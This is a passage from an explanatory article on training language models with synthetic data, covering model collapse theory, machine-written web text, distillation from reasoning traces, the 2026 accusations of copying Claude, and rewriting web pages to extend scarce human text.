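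This is the basis for the widely quoted claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. "Collapse" here means that more data stops helping, not that the model produces gibberish. The example also uses a value of c² that the researchers class as very low quality. With data they class as high quality, the limit would be a tenth as high.

The researchers also tested the idea on GPT-2 models, using children's stories and imitations written by a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Even moderate amounts of imitated text slowed the fall in loss. They predicted from their theory that the loss would eventually level off. Kang and colleagues later trained more than 1,000 models and found mixed evidence of collapse.

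In another GPT-2 test, the team trained models of three sizes only on imitations. The larger models did better up to about 10 billion tokens, but beyond 30 billion the smaller ones had lower loss. A larger model can probably learn the generator's quirks more closely, which hurts its results when it is tested on the original stories.

### Which assumptions separate the two results

The findings of Gerstgrasser and Dohmatob can both be true because the researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require the error to keep growing from one generation of models to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues already count it as collapse when more data no longer reduces the error. *Model non-collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition.

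The two analyses also make different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. In the accumulation analysis, every round adds new random noise, which partly cancels out across rounds. In the mixture analysis, all the synthetic data shares the same mistake, and averaging can't remove it. Language models probably make both kinds of error. An occasional wrong date is noise, but a model that has learned the wrong capital for Tanzania, as Alpaca had, will probably repeat it in thousands of documents.

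Even the more optimistic result offers little reason to train on unfiltered model output. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, adding synthetic data never lowers the error compared with using the original dataset alone, and it can raise the error by up to 64.5%, even though keeping the original data limits the damage.

Later theory has narrowed the conditions under which accumulation is safe. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical assumptions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also showed that, without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly in artificially constructed cases. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that the limit on the error disappears if a model trains on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards,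 instead of on a mixture.

A small amount of outside data can prevent collapse in simple models. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), researchers believe that as little as one outside data point could be enough. The height example makes this plausible, because if one of the 100 heights in every round comes from a real person, the expected variance settles at about two thirds of the original instead of falling to zero. However, ICTP, an Italian physics institute that took part in the research, points out that the models studied differ from realistic neural networks. Losing a third of the variance would also remove a considerable share of rare cases.

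### How much of the web is machine-written

The web now contains a substantial amount of AI-written text. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran a detector on 490,000 English-language pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among those dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

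The 35% figure is less certain. Pew Research Center could find publication dates for only 10% to 15% of pages, so the figure rests on at most about 1,500 pages from that snapshot, which were not randomly selected. The detector also counts human writing that AI has substantially edited. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. But a commercial detector from the same company gave the same result on 96% of pages, and another study, using the Internet Archive, also estimated 35% for newly published websites.

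In 2026 the share of machine-written text was about 9% on .com sites, 5% on .org and 1% on .edu and .gov. A developer who favours the sites of universities and public bodies would therefore collect much less machine-written text than average.

So far this looks much more like accumulation than replacement. Nine out of ten pages in the latest snapshot showed no significant signs of AI, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, a 10% share of AI-written text would set the limit on the error at 1% of c². But AI-written pages may already be making the web's style more uniform. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had about doubled in frequency since 2023, and that phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled.

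### A training method that ignores easy tokens

Developers who can't remove all the machine-written text could change how models learn from it. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to text it hasn't seen. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, uses the normal loss for tokens to which the model gave a probability of 90% or less. The loss for all other tokens is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Training then concentrates on less predictable text, where rare content is more likely to be. Parker (2026) reported in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that the work later appeared in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence.

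The team tested the method on two models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Training ran in six stages. Before each new stage, the latest model rewrote the whole previous dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. The human share of the dataset fell from 100% to about a sixth. This setup is harsher than ordinary accumulation because no original text survives unchanged from one stage to the next.

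According to the paper's abstract, the method lets a model tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses. That figure comes from a test of how well Llama recalled facts from the first batch of text as the models repeatedly rewrote it. Guessing would score 50%, and the team counted any score below 75% as failure. The model failed between the first and second rewriting with normal training, and after three rewritings with the new method. The paper's conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7 times, without explaining the difference.

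The new method helps less on general benchmarks. Llama's average on three tests after training on Wikipedia text fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with normal training, and from 67.8% to 61.1% with the new method. The new method produced a better model from the start, but its scores fell about as much. It may be a useful way to train, but there is only limited evidence that it reduces collapse.

### Why checking the output changes the theory

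All these analyses assume that developers train on whatever the previous model produces. A chain of models trained this way can't gain information about the original data, because each model is trained only on its predecessor's output. A developer who checks the output adds information from outside the chain, even without writing any new text.

Suppose the same teacher, which solves 60% of its problems, is paired with an imperfect checker that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Out of every 100 solutions, 57 correct ones and 4 wrong ones pass, so 93% of the text for the next model is correct. With the checker, errors shrink from one generation to the next instead of persisting or growing. The checker doesn't have to be able to solve the problems. Running a program or comparing an answer with a known result is enough.

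In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, in their setting, errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by verifying its own output. In practice, self-checking works only if the model recognises mistakes better than it avoids them. For example, if 60% of its solutions are correct and it accepts right and wrong ones equally often, 60% of the accepted solutions will still be correct.

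Selection can also make collapse worse. Beam search, for example, selects the most typical text, and a quality filter that prefers polished, conventional prose could have the same effect. Even a perfect check for correctness doesn't preserve variety, because the accepted solutions will mostly be for problems the model already solves easily. Developers therefore need to check for accuracy and separately make sure that difficult and unusual cases remain in the data.

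### Which practical cases resemble the experiments

Few developers have a reason to train a long chain of models, each on nothing but the unfiltered output of the one before. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that collapse has not occurred in any AI system in active use. The models trained in 2023 to imitate chatbots learned from unfiltered answers, but each started from a base model trained on human text, so mistakes could not build up from one model to the next in the same way.

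Pretraining on machine-written textbooks comes closer to model collapse. The experimental phi-4 model trained only on machine-written text did worse than its predecessor on general knowledge but better at programming. This is much milder than the nonsense about jackrabbits, but it resembles the early stage of collapse, in which a model loses minor facts but keeps its common skills, and it appeared after only one generation. Rewriting web pages is safer, especially if developers keep the originals in the training data, because each page supplies the facts again.

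For web text, the greatest risk is to subjects and languages with little human writing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that models may degrade earlier and more severely in languages with few resources. An average score could easily miss this, since a model can get much worse at a small language with little effect on its overall loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes a more targeted measure, the estimated chance that a model's coverage of a chosen rare category will fall below a set level within a given number of training rounds.

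## 2025 and 2026: Training on reasoning traces, and how much rival laboratories gain from it

The student models of 2023 learned from fairly short answers because their GPT-4-class teachers mostly wrote short ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave developers much longer text to train on. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 but hid its full reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which let users read every step. Developers soon found that small models learned a great deal from these reasoning traces. By 2026 the leading American companies were accusing Chinese rivals of copying their models' output on a large scale.

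### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

One problem in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, asks how far a man drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. A student trained only on answers sees the question followed by 999,000. It has to raise the probability of that number with no hint of where the number came from. A trace breaks the calculation up. A year has three four-month periods, so the man drives 111,000 miles a year, and nine years make 999,000. The student now minimises

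−log p(step 1 | question) − log p(step 2 | question, step 1) − … − log p(answer | question, all steps)

Each term is a small prediction that the student can learn, and the same steps work for other distances and periods.

The trace also helps when the trained model answers a new question. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers at once has to do all the arithmetic in a few tokens. A model that writes out its steps gets more computation and can use its earlier results. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 solved 62% of a set of competition problems from 2024, writing about 8,800 tokens of reasoning for each, while GPT-4o solved 25% and wrote about 700 tokens. Making more attempts helps less than writing a longer one, because separate attempts cannot build on one another. On AIME, an American school competition with 30 difficult problems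 a year, GPT-4o solved 9.3%, and taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to only 13.4%.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compared training on answers with training on reasoning traces. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters, either on questions with final answers or on questions with traces from one of three commercial models. The table shows the percentage of test problems each fine-tuned model solved.

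| Training data | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The traces raised the share of school problems the student solved from almost none to half. On MATH, they raised its score by at most five points over training on answers alone. The student was probably good enough at arithmetic to learn from the easier traces, but not good enough at algebra and geometry to learn from the harder ones.

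DeepSeek trained a student with half as many parameters that solved 84% of 500 problems selected from MATH, so the small gain here does not show that a model of this size can't learn competition mathematics. But DeepSeek's student started from a base model specialised in mathematics and learned from about 800,000 examples, while Allouah and colleagues used training sets of about 5,000 problems. They also limited each training example to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a difficult problem.

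The length of a trace seems to matter in itself. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 12,000 traces that averaged 11,600 tokens, and it scored 51.4% across four tests. When they removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, marked by words such as "wait", the score fell to 26.3%. They concluded that self-reflection is essential, but the edit had removed nearly all the reasoning, leaving traces that averaged only 330 tokens. Another model, trained only on complete traces of up to 8,192 tokens, scored 42.3%, although it also had fewer examples.

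### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek built its training set by having a partly trained version of R1 attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct solutions. It also discarded traces that were hard to read or mixed several languages. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, translation and other general tasks. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion, about 0.03% as many as in Llama 3's pretraining corpus.

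The company fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on this set for two or three epochs, and used no reinforcement learning on them. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model when its own attempts reached correct answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
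|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, R1's traces | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, R1's traces | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, R1's traces | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion, R1's traces | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

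The smallest student, which can run on a phone, beat GPT-4o at mathematics. It was far behind in science and programming, where reasoning could not make up for the knowledge it lacked. The base model also mattered among the largest students. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student did slightly better on AIME than a Llama student more than twice its size.

Copying also worked much better than reinforcement learning for a model of the same size. The reinforcement learning run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or over five million attempts in total. The resulting model still scored 26 points lower than the student trained on 800,000 ready-made examples. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally, while a teacher can show it reasoning that it would almost never produce by itself. In DeepSeek's early reinforcement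 learning trials, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters barely improved and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek estimated that training R1 and its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, took about $284,000 in rented computing, not counting the base model. Creating the fine-tuning data cost about $10,000. Copying a strong model is cheap once someone has paid to develop it. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

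### A thousand examples or a million

Two teams soon found they could get much of this improvement from very few examples. The first, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), collected 59,000 questions for *s1* and had a Gemini model write a trace for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and any that two untuned Qwen models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

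The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. The team then made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised the score to 17 problems, one fewer than the Gemini teacher solved. With only 30 problems, differences of one or two mean little, but the model also improved from 84.0% to 92.6% on the 500 MATH problems.

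Only 54% of the solutions in the training set were correct. The team left the wrong ones in because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, and the result suggests the model mostly learned that. Training on all 59,000 examples added little, while training on 1,000 examples chosen at random worked much worse than training on the selected ones.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples in *LIMO*. They began with tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept 817 that the best available reasoning models often got wrong. Their model, built from the same Qwen model as s1, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. An earlier approach with more than 100 times as many examples had scored only 6.5% on AIME. That is a poor baseline, because the original Qwen model had scored 26.7% in the s1 team's test, so training on the larger dataset had apparently made it worse.

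From this, Ye and colleagues argued that a model trained on enough mathematics in pretraining needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. They point out that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, about twice the whole training set of Llama 2. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023 applied to reasoning, and the small size of the dataset supports it. Even at 10,000 tokens per trace, 817 examples contain about 8 million tokens, far too few to teach competition mathematics from nothing.

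However, more examples keep helping. Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments to find the best way to build a large set of reasoning traces, then used that method to produce 1.2 million examples. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on these to make OpenThinker3. The table combines results from several of their experiments with that starting model.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond |
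|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| 12,000 | 34.0 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 89.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

GPQA scores jumped too much after the first 12,000 examples for the student to have learned that much science. Random guessing would score 25% on these multiple-choice questions, so the untuned model had probably failed to apply the science it had already learned or to give its answer in the expected form. Scores on MATH levelled off early, but those on AIME kept rising up to a million examples. The hardest problems seem to require skills that the base model is weak in and needs more practice to develop.

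The s1 results also fit this picture. Training on 1,000 traces raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, while DeepSeek's 800,000 brought a model of the same size to 72.6%. The 1,000 traces therefore gave about half the gain of the 800,000, although the two models had different teachers. The OpenThoughts model, which is smaller than s1, scored lower with 12,000 examples than s1 did with 1,000.

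A weaker base model can gain nearly as much and still end up well behind. Trained on 100,000 of the same examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME, while the Qwen model improved from 15.0% to 54.3%. The difference between base models suggests that fine-tuning partly unlocks ability a model already has. The traces also seem to teach something new, since otherwise one would expect the gains to stop after a few thousand examples. The unlocking appears to come first.

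Guha and colleagues also tried several ways of checking answers and discarding doubtful ones, but none was clearly better than keeping everything. In an earlier version of the project, removing wrong solutions improved a 32-billion-parameter student by 2.4 points but made a 7-billion-parameter student 3.1 points worse. Filtering may fail to help because teachers make most of their mistakes on hard problems, so removing wrong solutions also removes the most instructive questions. These results cover only a single round of copying from a capable teacher, so they do not show that a long chain of models, each trained on the previous one's outputs, could do without checks.

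OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by an average of 12.4 points on 12 tests, but part of that lead is doubtful. The comparison uses a GPQA score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's student, while DeepSeek reported 49.1% and a separate test in *OpenThoughts* found 48.8%. With either of those higher scores, the average lead would still be about 11 points.

### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

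A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Guha and colleagues gave the same questions to three models and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each set of answers. R1 was the strongest of the three, 8 points ahead of Alibaba's QwQ-32B on GPQA Diamond and 23 points ahead on a set of Indian engineering entrance problems. But students that learned mathematics from QwQ-32B averaged 44.2% across eight tests, compared with 41.6% for R1's students and 30.6% for those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

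Claude 3.7 was also a worse teacher than R1. When the OpenThoughts team had both models answer the 1,000 questions from s1, the student trained on Claude's traces scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 and 51.5% on GPQA, while the one trained on R1's scored 56.7% and 63.6%. Changing the teacher for only the programming or science examples in a larger set made much less difference, and the students trained on Claude's traces did slightly better on a few tests.

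Allouah and colleagues found a similar result, though they weren't looking for it. The teacher in their main experiment was an open 7-billion-parameter student model from DeepSeek. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 57% on GSM8K after learning from it, slightly higher than with any of the three commercial teachers.

A student model can learn only from steps it can follow. A strong teacher may write "by symmetry, the probability is one half" where a weaker one counts the cases. Both are correct, but a small student that cannot work out the symmetry will learn to use the phrase without learning when it applies. Style may matter too. QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student in the OpenThoughts test, so its writing style was probably closer to the student's own. That would fit the earlier finding that small web-browsing models do worse when they must learn a teacher's style as well as its decisions.

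In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) tested the effect of the style of reasoning traces in October 2026. Wang started with 5,000 examples of programming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, including its reasoning. Wang kept the questions and answers but replaced the reasoning with traces in the style of the Qwen family, then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. The table shows the results, in percent, on two sets of short programming problems.

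| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Written in Qwen's style | Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |

Traces in a familiar style did better by 3.7 and 7.1 points. But Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family, was by far the worst of these teachers, so a familiar style is not enough. Wang concluded that a teacher must be both capable and easy for the student to follow.

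This is weak evidence. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores swung widely during training. On HumanEval+, the student trained on Fable 5's reasoning scored 66.5% partway through, then 33.5%, then 64.6% at the end, so a lead of 3.7 points means little. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints. Wang also promotes a data service based on the method. The OpenThoughts comparison of teachers better supports the general point.

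The most advanced model on the market is therefore not automatically the best source for a company that wants to copy a rival. Hidden reasoning also makes commercial models less useful, although Allouah and colleagues found that student models could learn a fair amount from summaries of the reasoning. A free model with complete traces may be the better teacher for mathematics, but a leading commercial model has more to offer on tasks that no open model can do.

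### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September.

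Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it is well placed to count the exchanges. But it has a commercial interest in the matter, and it cannot tell from its logs what the other companies did with the text. They might have trained on it, used it to grade their own models' answers, or compared Claude with their own products.

DeepSeek had already responded to an older suspicion that it had built R1 by copying OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

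DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. The model was released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have been trained on traces from any reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore develop longer reasoning without copying it, but the experiment doesn't establish what R1 was trained on and has no bearing on the later accusation about Claude.

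### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic's figure sounds enormous, but its size depends on what one compares it with. Suppose each exchange were as long as the average example in DeepSeek's own fine-tuning set, 5,355 tokens. The total would be

16 million × 5,355 ≈ 86 billion tokens

The true average could be quite different, because DeepSeek's examples include full reasoning, which Claude's customers may not have received, and general questions are shorter than programming tasks. The table uses the averages for different parts of DeepSeek's set. It compares each total with the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's pretraining corpus and the 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

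| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of a 15-trillion-token corpus | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,420 (general questions) | 23 billion | 0.15% | 1.1 times |
| 5,355 (average of the whole set) | 86 billion | 0.6% | 4.3 times |
| 7,436 (programming) | 119 billion | 0.8% | 6 times |

This would be negligible as pretraining text, but it is a lot of fine-tuning text, about 20 times what DeepSeek used to train its six student models. The exchanges could also be much longer if they came from programming agents, which read whole files and send the conversation so far with every request. The examples Wang used had up to 256,000 tokens of context. But most of the text in such exchanges is repeated context, code and program output, and the teacher model wrote only a small part of it.

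At 5,355 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected about 70 billion tokens, Moonshot 18 billion and DeepSeek 0.8 billion. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth the size of the set it generated with its own model. But 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could still be very useful for teaching a skill that a laboratory's own models lack, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples to improve a model substantially. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much a rival gained.

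### Whether copying explains how quickly rivals catch up

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that copied data explains why other laboratories catch up with the leaders so quickly. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and the researcher Beren Millidge think the data mainly gives these laboratories a starting point, and that most of their progress comes from their own later training.

The experiments with small models support Patel's view. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student gained far more from copied traces than an identical model did from millions of its own attempts. The s1 team also needed less than half an hour of training on copied traces to bring an ordinary model close to its teacher on AIME. If a leading laboratory spends months discovering how to train a skill, a rival that can collect good examples of that skill may be able to skip much of the work.

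The evidence from large models suggests the opposite. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experimental forerunner of R1, began reinforcement learning from the base model, without example traces. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, which started with a few thousand example traces and had further fine-tuning, reached 79.8%. A laboratory with a strong base model and enough hardware could therefore reach nearly the same level in mathematics without traces to copy.

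The examples and later training helped R1 more in other areas. R1-Zero scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and R1 scored 65.9%. On AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero won 24.7% of comparisons and R1 won 87.6%. DeepSeek changed several things between the two models, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the example answers. But they suggest that copying helps most on tasks where a computer can't easily check the result, such as writing clearly or making a sensible plan.

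Reinforcement learning can also further improve a model trained on copied data. Two groups applied it to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which had learned only by copying, one using 57,000 problems and the other 119,000. In tests by Guha and colleagues, the resulting models averaged 52.9% and 51.6%, some 7 to 10 points above the original student. Lambert and Millidge expect a rival to use copied data this way, as a starting point for further training. However, OpenThinker3 scored 55.3% without any reinforcement learning, because it had a larger and better set of traces. For models of this size, improving the copied data helped at least as much as the additional training.

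The results from these small student models are a poor guide to how much a company would gain when trying to match the best model in the world. The students had much stronger teachers, and most still performed worse than those teachers. A company near the frontier has less to gain from each example, and it cannot overtake the leader merely by reproducing the leader's answers. It also needs a base model capable of learning from those answers, and 86 billion tokens are too few to train one.

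Lambert and Millidge therefore have the better explanation of how a rival builds a leading model. Patel's argument is stronger on how long it takes to catch up with a rival, especially in skills that are hard to check. None of the three accused laboratories has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without a competitor's output, so how much time copying saved them is unknown.

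## 2025 and 2026: How far rewriting stretches a fixed supply of human text

Copied answers and reasoning traces provide far too little text for pretraining. Rewritten web pages, as in WRAP and Nemotron-CC, are still the most promising source of extra text. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how much rewritten text to use, what it costs to produce, and how far it extends a limited supply of human text.

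### The best share of rewritten text

Kang and colleagues used their 1,000-odd models to compare mixtures of human and machine-written text. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote some of it, either as clear prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters, taking only their topics from the web pages.

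Rewritten text worked well only when mixed with web text. With the larger amounts of training data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no better than web text, and the researchers projected that it would be worse for larger models. Textbook-style text by itself did clearly worse. Replacing a third of the web text with textbook-style text began to help after about 20 billion tokens, but replacing two thirds did not.

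A finer search, with about 400 models, found that the best share of clear prose was about 30% at every scale. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. These figures are approximate because the search tested 20% and 50% but no shares in between. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

Larger rewriting models did not always produce better training text. The team had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on each version. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was consistently better than text from the smallest one. When the largest model rewrote pages as questions and answers, the results were about as good as the 8-billion-parameter model's, but its rewrites in clear prose were worse. This test used short training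 runs and mixtures with at most 20% rewritten text.

Mixtures may work because they fill gaps in each source. Kang and colleagues found that every training set had too few of some tokens that were common in the test texts, and that the models predicted those tokens badly. But Common Crawl wasn't the best training text, even though it had the widest vocabulary and resembled the test texts most closely.

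Unfiltered web pages have many flaws that rewriting can fix, so a developer who starts with better text may gain less from it. These models also had as much fresh web text as they needed. A developer who has run out of fresh text has to compare rewriting with training on the same text again.

### What repetition can achieve with unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become if its text were fixed and its compute unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with only 10 million parameters.

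Models this large can memorise their training text. With ordinary settings, the loss on new text fell for a while and then rose with further passes, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was stronger regularisation, which discourages memorisation. The researchers used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only patterns that keep recurring can hold a parameter far from zero. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as models grew, following

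L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. By this formula, no single model trained this way could get below 3.43 on this text, however large it was.

An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat 3.43. To build an ensemble, the researchers trained several models separately on the same text, with different random starting points, and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to learn somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one model's predictions. The table shows how much more human text the ordinary method would need to match each result.

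| Method | Text needed by the ordinary method to match it | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Measured |
| One infinitely large model, strong weight decay | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Measured |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

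Training the five large models for 16 passes each, about the best setting for ensembles of this size, takes roughly 10,000 times the compute of a balanced run on the same text. Using an ensemble also takes more compute than using a single model, since every member has to process every question. Distillation removes most of the extra compute needed to answer questions. A single 300-million-parameter student, trained on the human text plus text from an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

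A student could even learn from a teacher of its own size. A 300-million-parameter model generated text without any prompt, and a new model of the same size was trained on a mixture of that text and the original text. The student beat its teacher and reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit for a single conventionally trained model of any size. One theory is that the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting weights, so the result resembles an ensemble of two models.

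The researchers repeated the main comparisons with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains. They also trained an existing Llama model further on 4 billion tokens from a dataset of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the dataset. The comparison favors the ensemble because the single model used an earlier team's settings. Better settings and repetition of the 4 billion tokens alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%.

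### Adding rewritten versions

Rewriting adds less to this well-tuned baseline than the earlier speed-ups might suggest. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used the same 200 million tokens, from 164,000 documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Mixing in the rewrites reduced a 300-million-parameter student's loss from 3.55 to 3.41, about as much as having 1.48 times the human text. More rewrites would probably have added little, because the loss was already levelling off.

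The team also joined all the versions of a document into one long text, which they call a megadoc. Megadocs that ended with the original raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. Another kind, which inserted machine-written explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, raised it to 1.80. Part of the benefit came from longer training, since models could take about five times as many steps on megadocs before they overfitted. Rewriting also improved ensembles, so the gains from the two methods are at least partly separate.

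The Llama model that did the rewriting had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may have come from its own knowledge. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training the generating model on the corpus alone. The team pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model, found pairs of related documents in its corpus, and trained it to produce the second document of a pair from the first. The model then generated new documents from individual originals. Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it produced an essay on espresso machines and a piece promoting one of the cafés. The team then trained a new model from scratch on the human and generated text together.

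In the smaller of two experiments, every model trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline saw the same 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times and averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion generated tokens raised the average to 50.0%, while a model trained on 200 billion different tokens of human text scored 53.2%. The generated text therefore gave 42% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much human text.

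In the larger test, with 50 billion human tokens and 1 trillion tokens of training, the proportion was 48%. The increase may not reflect progress, because the team had only 482 billion unique tokens, so the comparison model had less than ten times as much human text as the baseline. Both gains were small, at 0.8 and 1.7 points. On one measure of how well the models predicted web text, generated documents gave only about a sixth of the improvement that more human text did. An automated check found factual errors in 9% of the generated documents, compared with 2% of real ones.

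### SynPro

Yang and colleagues' model received no feedback on whether its documents were useful. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a rewriter to produce text useful for training a particular student model. Their method, SynPro, starts with OLMo 2, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The model either rephrases a document or turns it into another form, such as questions and answers or a comparison.

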